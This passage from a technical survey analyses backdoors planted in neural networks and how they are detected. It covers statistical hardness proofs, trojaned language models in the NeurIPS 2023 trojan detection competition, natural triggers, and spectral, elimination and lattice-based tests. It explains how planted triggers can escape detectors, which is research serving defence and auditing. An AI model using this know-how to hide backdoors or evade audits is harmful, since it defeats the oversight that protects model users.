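The experiment doesn't show a backdoor that is both this strong and statistically hidden. With only about three inputs per output, √(m/n) is 0.57, and simply adding up the squared weights detects the plant with an advantage of about 0.16. Bogdanov and colleagues say they can make the distance between colliding pictures orders of magnitude smaller than between others of the same category, depending on how well hidden the plant has to be, but they leave the exact distance to future work. An honest matrix of this shape has one working sign vector on average when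 the limit on each output is 4.2. If the trainer lowers the limit to 0.28, the average falls to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and exhaustive search would expose the plant almost without error.

At the limit of 4.2, an outsider can do better without the key. Adding z changes a typical output by about 2.4, compared with 28 for random signs, an improvement by a factor of 11. An outsider can take a real-valued vector that the layer sends to zero, scale it to fit the range available around a mid-gray picture, and round it. By a rough calculation, this changes a typical pixel by 38 levels and each output by only about 8. A random change of the same size would move each output by about 1,000, so the outsider's improvement is a factor of about 130. If only the absolute change in output counts, altering one pixel by one level also does better than adding z. A sign vector needs many more inputs per output before it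 can be statistically hidden and still beat these methods.

Another set of tests used a single layer with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The planted vector gave outputs 190 to 390 million times smaller than those from the best vector that three simple algorithms could find. Here too, the planted vectors were far better than any that occur by chance. With 10 outputs, the probability that a matrix without a planted vector contains one this good is below 10⁻⁶⁰.

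Bogdanov and colleagues think such plants may still escape every fast test, but they have not proved it. They tried LLL, a classic algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, on matrices with up to 50 inputs and 10 inputs for every 3 outputs. It failed to find the planted vector when κ was at least 10^(−m/3). For 50 inputs and 15 outputs, that threshold is 0.00001, while the smallest κ that occurs by chance is about 0.1. Between these values, exhaustive search can detect the plant but LLL misses it. This is weak evidence about fast tests in general, because it covers only small matrices and one algorithm.

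### What the owner controls

The owner of z cannot choose a harmful output and attach it to a chosen trigger, as the corrupt contractor in the loan example would want to. Adding z to an application that the bank would refuse gives another that it would refuse. The owner also has little control over how the altered input looks, since it is always the original plus a multiple of the same fixed pattern. In an image with 256 gray levels, adding z once changes each pixel by one level, which nobody would notice and few networks would react to. The effect becomes substantial only when the owner adds a large multiple of z, which also multiplies the change in output. Bogdanov and colleagues list stronger forms of control as an open question.

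They also suggest a benign use, as proof of who trained a model. The trainer keeps z secret and reveals it if somebody disputes the model's origin. Anyone can then check the claim by running the network on the all-zero input and on z, and comparing the outputs, which should be almost the same. Under the lattice assumption, nobody else could have produced such a vector in polynomial time. Knowing z is therefore strong evidence of having planted it, even though z looks like the vectors that occur by chance.

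Once the trainer reveals z, others can copy it and claim the model as theirs. The trainer could avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that one knows a secret without disclosing it. Bogdanov and colleagues expect this to be practical because the check is simple. However, the proof identifies whoever drew the first layer. If another company kept that layer and trained new later layers that meet the second condition, z would also pass the check on its network.

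## What counts as natural in a trained network

Under the null distribution for a frozen random layer, every weight is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. An auditor can therefore calculate how probable any given matrix is, and all the proofs about random weights depend on that. Trained networks have no formula for this probability, because training changes the starting weights through a long series of small adjustments, each of which depends on the ones before. Running the training procedure produces one sample from the resulting distribution, but not the probability of that sample.

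An auditor who knows the exact training procedure can partly do without the formula by training 99 honest models and calculating some statistic of the weights for each. If the suspect model came from the same procedure, it has only a 1 percent chance of having the largest value of the hundred. But training a large language model 99 more times would be prohibitively expensive. A surprising value is also at most evidence that the model came from a different procedure, which may be just as honest. A realistic null distribution would have to cover the data, architectures and learning rates that honest trainers choose, in the right proportions.

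Results from TrojAI, the US program that tested backdoor detectors on thousands of models, suggest that such choices matter. Reese and colleagues looked at clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. In most of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4 to 14 percent of the clean models. In one round on text classifiers, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible sources. In some rounds, the misjudged models also tended to have stronger adversarial training, which exposes a model to slightly altered inputs to make it more robust. Reese and colleagues could not tell whether these choices gave the models real weaknesses or only made them unfamiliar to the detectors.

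### Detecting every possible backdoor

Pichler and colleagues require a detector to work for every null distribution, so they don't have to choose one. In their setup, clean training examples come from one distribution and altered examples from another, and the total variation distance between them is at least 1 − β, for some small β. They compare four types of detector.

| Type | What the detector receives |
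|---|---|
| 0 | The trained weights and some fresh clean examples |
| 1 | The training data and some fresh clean examples |
| 2 | The training data and the exact distribution of clean examples |
| 3 | The training data and the exact distributions of clean and altered examples |

Each type can do at least as well as the one above it. For example, a Type 1 detector can train a model on the data and then do whatever a Type 0 detector does. Someone auditing a downloaded model is in the position of a Type 0 detector. A Type 3 detector faces the standard statistical problem of choosing between two known distributions.

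Pichler and colleagues prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, no Type 2 detector can guarantee an error below one half. For every such detector, there is some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it does no better than guessing. Type 0 and Type 1 detectors have less information, so the same holds for them.

For example, suppose there are a trillion possible examples, all equally likely in clean data, and the attacker replaces the whole training set with examples from a secret list of a billion. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999, and a Type 3 detector, which has the list, will detect the replacement at once. Without the list, a detector that receives a thousand training examples can only look for repeats. A thousand random draws from a billion contain a repeat in only about one in 2,000 data sets, so repeats will rarely reveal the attack. They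 become common only when the number of draws approaches the square root of the list's length, about 32,000. If the number of possible examples is infinite, the attacker can make the list as long as necessary.

When the number of possible examples |X| is finite, the same square root appears in the theorem. To keep the error at or below α against every backdoor, a Type 2 detector needs a training set of at least about

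√(β × |X| × ln(1/(2α)))

examples. Pichler and colleagues calculated this minimum for well-known data sets, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001.

| Data set | Possible examples | Minimum size of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ | 10¹⁸¹²⁵² |
| CIFAR-10 (small color pictures) | 256³⁰⁷² | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| MNIST in black and white (handwritten digits) | 2⁷⁸⁴ | 10¹¹⁶ |
| Adult (census records) | 7 × 10²¹ | 10⁹ |
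| Heart Disease (patient records) | 3 × 10¹³ | 10⁵ |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 2 million | 10 |

Of these datasets, only Iris, with 150 flowers, is larger than its minimum. Exceeding the minimum doesn't guarantee detection. The paper also gives a size that is sufficient for detection, which for Iris is about 44 trillion examples, even if the attacker alters every one.

These numbers describe the worst case, in which the attacker can tailor the backdoor to the detector. The theorem does not provide a single backdoor that escapes all detectors. It also allows clean data that look nothing like photographs and altered data that would not produce a useful backdoor. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in particular situations, and conclude that each one must assume something about the data or the attacker. For example, if the possible distributions let a detector learn from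 clean examples to recognize foreign ones, a Type 1 detector with enough clean examples does almost as well as a Type 3 detector.

### Triggers as ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with real photographs in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in the ImageNet training set and left the labels unchanged. When a classifier was trained on these pictures, its predictions shifted toward "cat" whenever a hat appeared in another picture. The hat worked as a trigger even though the training set contained only plausible pictures with correct labels.

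An attacker may not need to alter a network's training. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". They also cite an earlier finding that deer antlers make classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to predict "deer". The tennis ball label is arguably correct, since the altered picture does contain one, but the antlers cause a clear mistake.

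"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" argues that without assumptions about the data, a trigger cannot be distinguished from any other feature a model learns, and it identifies the assumptions behind existing defenses. Some defenses assume that altered examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal representation, and others that the trigger is small. Others assume that altered examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones, or that useful natural features are more common than anything an attacker could add. Each defense fails against attacks that violate its assumption. For example, a defense that assumes a small trigger fails when the trigger is a hat.

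This argument from examples is weaker than a proof that the two distributions are close. Someone who knew how often cats wear hats in honestly collected photographs could notice that a training set contained too many cats in hats. The argument applies to a defender who lacks such knowledge, as is usual with large image collections.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on new examples with a certain feature, after training on exactly k examples that have it. The feature's strength is then

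g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the benefit of one more example. To illustrate this, they stamped a red square on 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed the labels of those images, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their practical method approximates such measurements and removes the examples that contain the strongest feature. If some natural feature were stronger than the planted one, they reason, it would itself make a better backdoor, so a defense would have no reason to prefer removing the planted one. The method needs the training data, so it would not help the bank that has only a finished loan classifier. Nor does it establish whether anyone put the strongest feature there on purpose.

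### Natural triggers in classifiers

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 ordinary models from public repositories for patterns that work like planted triggers. They found 315, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9 percent of the image, produced the same wrong answer on 93.82 percent of 50,000 test images. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6 percent of the image. In a classifier of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90 percent of the test reviews. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315 natural triggers. Tao and colleagues attribute these triggers mainly to the composition of the training data.

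Reese and colleagues made a narrower comparison on traffic-sign classifiers with and without planted triggers. They optimized patches to make each model misread a sign. Large patches usually worked, whether or not the model had a backdoor. The planted triggers were small patches on the sign itself, and the search sometimes found the planted behavior. Among the small patches that worked more than 80 percent of the time on a kind of sign that had a planted trigger, 73 percent produced the planted wrong answer. Once they set aside such rediscoveries, clean and backdoored models responded to the patches in much the same way. None of the remaining small patches worked more than 80 percent of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues therefore regard natural triggers as a different and weaker kind of vulnerability.

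The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Tao and colleagues looked for counterparts to 20 kinds of attack, while Reese and colleagues tried patches of one shape, on models that had some training against altered images. A trigger that is unremarkable in one population of honest models can therefore stand out in another. A planted trigger can also stand out because it works better than natural ones do.

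### How often an alarm is right

Natural triggers cause false alarms, which outnumber correct ones when planted backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 is backdoored, as in the earlier example, even a detector that catches 95 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags only 5 percent of clean ones will be correct in fewer than 2 percent of its alarms.

For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1 in 1,000. Demonstrating a rate that low at the usual 95 percent confidence requires testing about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm. The test sets in TrojAI's first twelve rounds contained between 50 and 252 clean models each. Pichler and colleagues complain that many defenses are published without a false-alarm rate.

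The TrojAI teams' detectors often misjudged the same clean models, so combining detectors helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two detectors that each flag 5 percent of clean models would both flag only 0.25 percent.

### A clean model with noise added

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) construct the missing null distribution by adding normally distributed noise to some of the weights in the last layers of a fixed pretrained image classifier. Their planted models have the same noise plus a hidden structure that lets a small trigger make the model assign pictures to a chosen class. They prove that, if sparse PCA is hard, no fast test can tell the planted models from the noise-only ones with an advantage that stays above a fixed level as the layers grow. The theorem extends the idea behind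 the earlier ReLU construction from random one-layer networks to the kinds of image classifier that people use.

Choudhary and colleagues justify this null distribution by how the noisy models behave. The noise is meant to be small enough to leave the classifier's answers unchanged, so a noisy copy of a clean model is also clean. A detector that judges every model correctly must pass the noisy copy and flag the planted one, and to do this quickly, it would have to solve sparse PCA. Choudhary and colleagues state that their null distribution need not match what any training process produces. Their argument doesn't require a match, because a single family of clean models is enough to rule out a fast detector that is right about every model.

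An auditor may not need to distinguish planted models from clean models with the same kind of added noise. Honest suppliers don't normally add random noise to selected groups of weights before they release a classifier, so the auditor may never meet such a clean model. A test that recognized the noise would have zero advantage in the theorem's comparison, because it would flag clean and planted models equally often. In practice, it would flag the planted models and pass the ordinary honest ones. The theorem doesn't settle whether such a test exists when the auditor has only the suspect model, though an auditor with a copy of the original classifier could find the noise by subtracting one set of weights from the other. The same objection applies to the obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues.

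This null distribution would become realistic if many honest suppliers added such noise. Many suppliers already round weights to fewer digits to save memory, which also introduces small errors. But rounding typically affects all the weights in a layer, and its errors don't follow a normal distribution, so the proof doesn't apply to rounded models.

In the experiments, accuracy often separates the two distributions. Choudhary and colleagues tested three architectures on three image datasets. Noise alone lowered average accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, while planting lowered it by 0.2 to 9.1 points. The largest drop was for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on photographs of house numbers, where the noisy clean models averaged 94.3 percent (standard deviation 0.3) and the planted ones averaged 85.2 percent (standard deviation 5.2). A tester who flagged every model below 93 percent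 would catch most of the planted models and almost none of the clean ones.

Accuracy can be measured quickly, so a gap this large could not occur if the guarantee held at these sizes. The experiments don't contradict the theorem, because it describes only what happens as the layers grow. For vision transformers, a newer architecture, the average gap was at most 1.4 points, so accuracy would be a weaker clue. Accuracy is also less useful to an auditor who doesn't know what value to expect.

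Three published detectors did poorly. Choudhary and colleagues report an average advantage of 0.12, but they ignore the sign, so a detector's score also rises when it flags clean models more often than planted ones. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that an unusually small trigger can reach, flagged 33 percent of the planted models and 34 percent of the noisy clean ones. For the networks with large accuracy gaps, the bank would learn more from its simple check on applications it kept back.

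### Many triggers, but not the planted ones

Language models accept far more varied inputs than a traffic-sign classifier does. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) announced the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to find hidden triggers in them. The organizers altered two models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights, so that 1,000 secret triggers each produced one of 100 harmful strings, with ten triggers per string. Participants received the original and altered weights, all 100 strings, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 strings.

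*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) is an account by the team that won the contest for the smaller model. The team found inputs that produced every harmful string. It searched using the model's gradients, which indicate how changes to the input would affect the output. After tuning, the search took an average of 17 seconds per string on one processor. But the inputs it found were not the planted ones, and no other team identified those either.

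The competition's recall score measures how closely the submitted texts resembled the planted triggers, not the share of triggers found. For each planted trigger, the organizers took the most similar submitted text, scored the similarity by the word sequences the two had in common, and averaged the results. In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report that the winning team scored 0.167 for recall and 0.987 out of 1 for producing the harmful strings. They estimate that random sentences resembling the known triggers would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17. Straznickas and colleagues put random inputs at about 0.14 to 0.16 and say that no team exceeded 0.17. A later review of the results in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives 0.14 for random sentences and about 0.17 for the best teams. The best recall was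 therefore at most slightly better than chance.

One reason is that the planted triggers were often not the most effective ones. Straznickas and colleagues started their search from planted triggers and changed them in small steps to make the harmful string more probable. The search found an improvement for about two thirds of the planted triggers in the final small model and for more than 94 percent in the practice version. A search for the most effective input will therefore usually move away from the planted trigger, even if it starts there.

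The competition is good evidence that finding the exact trigger is hard, since the teams had much more information than an ordinary auditor would. It provides little evidence about how hard it is to detect that someone has tampered with a model, which Straznickas and colleagues think is probably much easier.

The unplanted triggers may not be natural either. The teams found them in models that the organizers had already altered, and planting may have created some of them. Straznickas and colleagues sometimes found a trigger for one harmful string within one to three steps when they started the search from a planted trigger for an unrelated string, which suggests that planting had linked the harmful strings to one another. Counting natural triggers would require running the same search on the original model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that larger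 models have more room for triggers that look like normal behavior, but does not test this.

### When natural behaviors can hide a planted one

None of these papers gives a condition for how common natural behaviors must be to hide a planted one in a trained network. But the reasoning used for constraint problems implies one, and checking it doesn't require a formula for the null distribution.

Suppose a fraction q of honest models contain at least one behavior of the planted kind. A tester with unlimited time can try every input up to some length and answer "planted" if any of them triggers such a behavior. This test never misses a planted model and gives a false alarm on a fraction q of honest ones, so its advantage is 1 − q. However it is planted, a behavior can be statistically invisible only if nearly every honest model already contains one of the same kind.

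For a planted behavior to be statistically invisible, such behaviors must be common in honest models, and usually their number must also vary little from model to model. Suppose a planter picks a behavior at random and then draws a model from the honest ones that have it. If all the behaviors are equally common in honest models, this multiplies each model's probability by N/E[N], where N is the number of such behaviors it contains. If honest models contain 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the best detector's advantage is at most 0.025. If half of them contain none and the other half contain 400, the average is still 200, but the best detector's advantage is 0.5.

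In practice, people plant behaviors by altering data or weights, rather than by choosing from a pool of honest models, and these changes can leave other traces. An abundance of similar natural behaviors is therefore necessary to hide a planted one, but not sufficient. A dishonest supplier could instead search an honest model for a natural trigger and sell the trigger. No test of the model could expose this supplier, because the model would be exactly what honest training produced.

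For misread images, the first part of the condition is plausible. Every model that Tao and colleagues searched had a natural trigger. But the 315 triggers they report are only the ones their search found, so it is unclear how steady the true numbers are. The answer also depends on how narrowly one defines the behavior. In the TrojAI traffic-sign models, small patches that fooled the classifier some of the time were common, but patches that almost always worked seemed to occur only where someone had planted them.

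A specific harmful action in response to a specific phrase is much less likely to arise by chance. For a crude estimate, suppose a language model answers every input with 15 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The probability that it gives one particular answer to a given input is 3 × 10⁻⁷¹. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of 20 tokens, so on average about 3 × 10²³ of them would produce that answer. Real models don't answer at random, but the estimate suggests why meaningless strings that trigger a given output might be plentiful.

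Now suppose the trigger must be an ordinary phrase unrelated to the harmful action, such as a remark about investing that makes the model write a damaging computer command. Even if there were 10³⁰ such phrases, the average number that worked by chance would be about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹. If real honest models are anything like this, almost none of them contain such a behavior, and a tester who tried every phrase would expose the plant. The plant therefore could not be statistically invisible, though it might still escape every fast test, because trying every phrase would take far too long.

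Many behaviors fall between these cases. When prompts mentioned Tibet, CrowdStrike measured a moderate shift in how often the model wrote insecure code, rather than a fixed response to a secret phrase. Honest training on a large, uneven collection of text could produce many such shifts. Researchers would have to count them in many honestly trained models before they could say whether a planted one would stand out.

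## Tests on the weights alone: averages, eigenvalues and algebra

An auditor who has only a model's weights can compute many statistics from them. For random weights, the null distribution is known, so the sensitivity of each statistic can be calculated exactly. For example, a layer might have 1,000 inputs and 4,000 hidden units, with four million weights that an honest trainer draws from the standard normal distribution.

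### Averages of single weights and pairs

In an honest layer, the average of all the weights has a standard deviation of 0.0005. A plant that shifted every weight by 0.002 would move the average by four standard deviations, and the best threshold would give an advantage of 0.95. The average of the squared weights is almost as sensitive and reveals a change of 0.3 percent in the weights' variance. But both averages fail to detect a plant that leaves each weight's distribution unchanged and only makes weights depend on one another.

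The auditor can detect the simplest kind of dependence by correlating the weights of each pair of inputs across the 4,000 units. Chance alone produces a correlation of about 0.016, but with 499,500 pairs, the largest chance correlation is usually close to 0.08. A planted correlation has to be larger than that to stand out.

Pairwise tests cannot detect a parity rule on three or more weights. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1, and the planter makes the product of three chosen weights positive in every unit. Any two of the three still behave like independent coin flips. With 1,000 inputs per unit, the auditor can check all 166 million triples, but a rule on 500 weights could involve any of about 10²⁹⁹ sets.

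Checking a fixed, published list of averages is weak protection, because a planter who knows the list can also adapt to it. The correction that Nagda and Raghavendra devised for edge counts applies far beyond cliques. For a manageable family of statistics that detects a plant only weakly and meets a technical condition, they show how to change the planted distribution slightly so that the family's signal falls to any chosen power of 1/n.

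### The largest eigenvalue

A planter can spread a direction over so many inputs that no single pair of inputs reveals it. Suppose the weight vectors have variance 2 instead of 1 along a direction that involves all 1,000 inputs equally. The weights on any two inputs then have a correlation of 0.001, a sixteenth of the chance variation. A spectral test combines all the pairs into one number, the largest eigenvalue of the weights' covariance matrix.

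In an honest layer, chance alone spreads the eigenvalues from about 0.25 to 2.25, and a planted direction with a little extra variance gets lost in that range. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché showed in 2005 that such effects have a sharp threshold. For d inputs and n units, let γ = d/n, and let 1 + θ be the variance along the planted direction. As the layer grows, the largest eigenvalue approaches

(1 + √γ)² if θ ≤ √γ

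(1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ) if θ > √γ

Here γ is 1/4, so the threshold for θ is 0.5.

| Extra variance θ | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 2.25 |
| 0.4 | 2.25 |
| 0.6 | 2.27 |
| 1 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.38 |

The largest eigenvalue varies by about 0.01 among layers of this size without a plant, so a plant with θ = 1 is unmistakable, while one with θ = 0.4 does not change the eigenvalue. For the table of +1s and −1s that represents a graph, the formula for the largest eigenvalue is k + n/k once the clique size k exceeds √n, which gives the value of 333 for a 300-vertex clique among 10,000 vertices.

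Someone who knew the planted direction could easily detect θ = 0.4. The variance measured along one fixed direction has a standard deviation of only 0.022, so a value of 1.4 lies 18 standard deviations above 1. An auditor who doesn't know the direction can still do a little better than guessing, with an advantage of 0.22, because the sum of all the squared weights rises by a little more than half a standard deviation.

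Spectral tests also miss plants that don't change the variance, such as the thin parallel layers in the Fourier-feature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. An auditor also learns less from these tests about trained network layers, because training creates directions with large variance. Large eigenvalues are therefore normal in those layers, and no formula gives the size at which one becomes suspicious.

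### Gaussian elimination

If the product of 500 secret weights is positive in every unit of the layer of +1s and −1s, any 499 of these weights are still independent coin flips, so no polynomial of degree below 500 has any advantage.

Gaussian elimination nevertheless detects the rule almost instantly. Write 0 for a weight of +1 and 1 for a weight of −1. A positive product means the secret positions contain an even number of ones. Each unit therefore gives one linear equation, modulo 2, in 1,000 unknowns that record which inputs belong to the secret set. Setting every unknown to zero always solves these equations. The probability that an honest layer has any other solution is below 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰, while a planted layer always has one. The auditor can therefore compute the rank, modulo 2, of the matrix of zeros and ones, which is 1,000 for an honest layer and at most 999 for a planted one.

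Now suppose each unit breaks the rule with probability 0.1. Someone who knew the 500 positions would find about 3,600 units that obey the rule, compared with 2,000 in an honest layer, a difference of 50 standard deviations. Exhaustive search would work too, because honest layers practically never contain a rule that so many units obey. But the units that break the rule raise the rank back to 1,000. Elimination needs about 1,000 correct equations, and 1,000 chosen at random are all correct about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵ tries.

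Błasiok, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller*, give the general reason. Elimination adds equations together, and their errors accumulate. If each equation is wrong with probability η, the sum of t equations is right with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ᵗ

With η = 0.1, that probability is 55 percent for ten equations, and for a hundred it exceeds one half by only one part in ten billion. A tester can therefore use short combinations of equations in which all the unknowns cancel, but random systems of moderate size contain only long ones. Detecting a random parity rule with noise is called learning parity with noise, and researchers conjecture that no fast algorithm can do it.

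Noise does not protect every system of equations. Błasiok and colleagues constructed systems that a fast test can detect even when a third of the equations are wrong. These systems are good expanders, which means that any small group of equations involves nearly as many different unknowns as possible. Expansion rules out short combinations of equations that cancel, and many researchers had believed that noise would protect any system with this property. The test treats the right-hand sides as a corrupted message in a Reed–Muller code, an error-correcting code built from polynomials, and decodes it. The systems have more equations than any fixed power of the number of unknowns, and the result does not cover randomly chosen equations. But Ghosal and colleagues based their encryption scheme partly on a similar assumption about expanders, over a larger number system, and Błasiok and colleagues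 regard their own example as a warning about that assumption.

### Lattice reduction

For a hidden periodic direction, the algebraic test is lattice reduction. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs, and there is a secret vector s of length 20 for which ⟨g, s⟩ is exactly a whole number for every unit's weight vector g. The auditor takes 101 units. Because 101 vectors in 100 dimensions are always linearly dependent, ordinary algebra gives multipliers c₁, …, c₁₀₁, not all zero, with

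c₁g₁ + … + c₁₀₁g₁₀₁ = 0

Taking the product of both sides with s gives

c₁k₁ + … + c₁₀₁k₁₀₁ = 0

where each k is the unknown whole number ⟨g, s⟩ for that unit. The auditor knows the multipliers and has to find fairly small whole numbers that satisfy this equation. The LLL algorithm can do so in polynomial time by treating the task as a search for a short vector in a lattice. Solving ordinary linear equations then gives s.

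The test requires extremely precise weights. There are about 10¹⁹⁴ plausible lists of 101 whole numbers, and by chance some of them come within about 10⁻¹⁹² of satisfying the equation. The planted list stands out only if the auditor knows the weights to more than about 192 digits, and LLL needs still more because it doesn't always find the shortest vector. Computers commonly store weights to about seven digits or fewer, so rounding alone would defeat this version of the test. Versions that use more units need fewer digits, but Wein describes LLL's tolerance for noise as very low. With enough noise in the layers, the hardness proof behind the Fourier-feature backdoor applies, and no fast test works if lattice problems are hard.

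Without noise, LLL can do far better than averages. Wein gives the example of a vector of +1s and −1s hidden in a random d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space. Low-degree polynomials find it only when d is well below √n, but LLL succeeds for every d up to n − 1. For n = 10,000, the limit is about 100 for low-degree polynomials and 9,999 for LLL.

### The low-degree conjecture

Since a little noise defeats both elimination and lattice reduction, it might defeat every fast test that does better than low-degree polynomials. Hopkins proposed a precise version of this idea in 2018. For graphs, it assumes that the honest procedure flips a fair coin for each edge, that the planted distribution treats all vertices alike, and that no polynomial of degree up to (log n)^(1+c), for some c > 0, achieves more than a bounded signal-to-noise ratio. Noise then replaces each edge, with some fixed probability,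 by a fresh coin flip. Hopkins conjectured that no polynomial-time test can tell the noisy planted graphs from honest ones with an error that tends to zero.

The degree slightly exceeds log n because spectral tests need about that degree. A polynomial can approximate the largest eigenvalue by raising all the eigenvalues to an even power p and adding the results. Suppose a matrix has 1,000 eigenvalues, all between −1 and 1 in the honest case, and planting raises one of them to 1.1. The honest sum is at most 1,000, and the planted sum is at least 1.1ᵖ, which exceeds 1,000 once p reaches 74. The required power grows in proportion to log n.

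The symmetry condition is also necessary. Holmgren and Wein pointed out in 2021 that a random codeword of a suitable error-correcting code is perfectly uniform on every small set of positions, yet a fast decoder can recognize it even after noise is added. Researchers hoped that shuffling the vertices would make such decoding impossible.

*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) showed that the general form of the conjecture fails even when the vertices are shuffled. The paper's planted graphs encode the values of a random polynomial over a finite field. A small set of these values is completely random, but a decoder that has many of them can recover the polynomial even if most are wrong. The shuffling hides which vertices hold the code, so the test tries every choice of about log n vertices. This takes time n^(O(log n)), whereas the general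 form of the conjecture predicted a nearly exponential time for these graphs. Because n^(O(log n)) is more than polynomial, the result does not disprove the conjecture about polynomial-time tests.

Buhai and colleagues also constructed an example with matrices of real numbers in which the largest eigenvalue distinguishes planted matrices from honest ones despite noise, but polynomials of degree up to roughly n^(1/3) do not. The entries of the honest matrices are not independent, so the example falls outside the conjecture. It still shows that low-degree polynomials can miss what even the simplest spectral test detects.

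By itself, a low-degree bound implies only that certain averages are similar under both distributions. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) proves that more follows once noise is added. For symmetric plants in matrices of normally distributed numbers, the count of any pattern of fixed size, such as triangles, has almost the same distribution in planted and honest matrices, so no threshold on such a count can reliably tell them apart. The proof does not yet cover patterns whose size grows like log n, as it would need to do to rule out spectral tests. For a list of bits whose planted distribution is unchanged by any reordering, the paper proves the stronger result that the plant is statistically undetectable after noise is added.

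### A rank test that works despite noise

*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the remaining version. In Mao's planted graphs, each vertex has a hidden label whose length is proportional to log n. Fixed polynomials of degree at most r, where r is at least 3, expand each label into a list of about (log n)ʳ bits. A random rule computes each edge from the lists of its two vertices, and a random relabeling shuffles the vertices. Mao chooses the labels so that no small group of lists adds up to zero modulo 2. This makes any set of up to about (log n)^(r−1) edges independent fair coin flips, so every polynomial up to that degree has an advantage of exactly zero, with or without noise.

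The test that identifies these graphs has four steps.

1. Take a number of anchor vertices proportional to log n, and √n other vertices. Any vertices will do.
2. For each of the other vertices, list its edges to the anchors as ones and its missing edges as zeros.
3. Extend each list with the products of its entries, up to a chosen number of entries at a time. A product is 1 only if all of its edges are present.
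4. Use the extended lists as the columns of a matrix and compute its rank modulo 2 by Gaussian elimination. If the columns are linearly dependent, answer "planted".

A small example shows why the products help. With 20 anchors and 200 other vertices, the original lists have only 20 entries, so the 200 columns are dependent in every graph. Adding all products of two entries, plus a constant 1, makes each list 211 entries long, and the 200 columns of an honest graph are then independent about 98 percent of the time. Suppose that in a planted graph, each edge to an anchor is a sum, modulo 2, of some of the 14 bits in the other vertex's label. Every entry in the longer list is then a sum of products of at most two label bits. There are 1 + 14 + 91 = 106 such products, so the 200 columns span at most 106 dimensions and must be dependent.

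Mao's graphs replace these simple sums with polynomials of degree r. A product of s edges is then a polynomial of degree at most rs in the label's bits. For a suitable s, these polynomials still span far fewer dimensions than there are columns.

The dependence persists under noise because each column involves so few edges. If noise replaces 2 percent of the edges in the example, each column stays untouched with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent. About 134 columns are then untouched, and they are still dependent because they lie in only 106 dimensions. Adding the damaged columns cannot make them independent. In larger graphs, the number of anchors grows only like log n, so enough columns stay untouched as long as the noise rate is below a constant. Elimination fails on the noisy parity rule, by contrast, because it has to combine hundreds of equations, each of which may be wrong.

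The test takes O(n²) time, which is proportional to the size of the graph, and a variant checks only about n^(1/4) log n possible edges. The test does not require the labels, the shuffling or the noise rate. Mao extends the result to symmetric tables of normally distributed numbers, where the test uses only their signs. Making such graphs is harder than detecting them, since nobody has found a polynomial-time method to choose suitable labels.

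A low-degree bound therefore doesn't prove that a plant is safe from fast tests, even if the plant is symmetric and noisy. Anyone who relies on such a bound must also rule out this kind of algebraic structure, and Mao leaves open how to state that condition. The bounds are still useful evidence, because Wein lists dozens of natural problems in which polynomials fail at about the same point as the best known algorithms, whereas the counterexamples were built to defeat the bounds. But people may now find such weaknesses faster. Mao reached the final construction and the rank argument in discussions with GPT-5.6, and used GPT-6 to speed up the test.

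The refutation does not disprove the planted clique hypothesis. When a clique is well below √n in size, the roughly √n vertices that the rank test examines usually include at most one clique vertex, so they look exactly like part of an honest graph. Hopkins's conjecture also never covered planted clique directly, because noise destroys a clique. In the earlier example, replacing 1 percent of the edges would remove about four of the 780 edges in the 40-vertex clique. The hardness of lattice problems is a separate assumption, and the proofs for the Fourier-feature and ReLU backdoors do not use the low-degree conjecture.

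### Explanations as tests

In Mao's graphs, the hidden labels explain why the matrix has such a low rank. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If the same were true of neural networks, an auditor might test for a plant by looking for the reason behind a surprising property.

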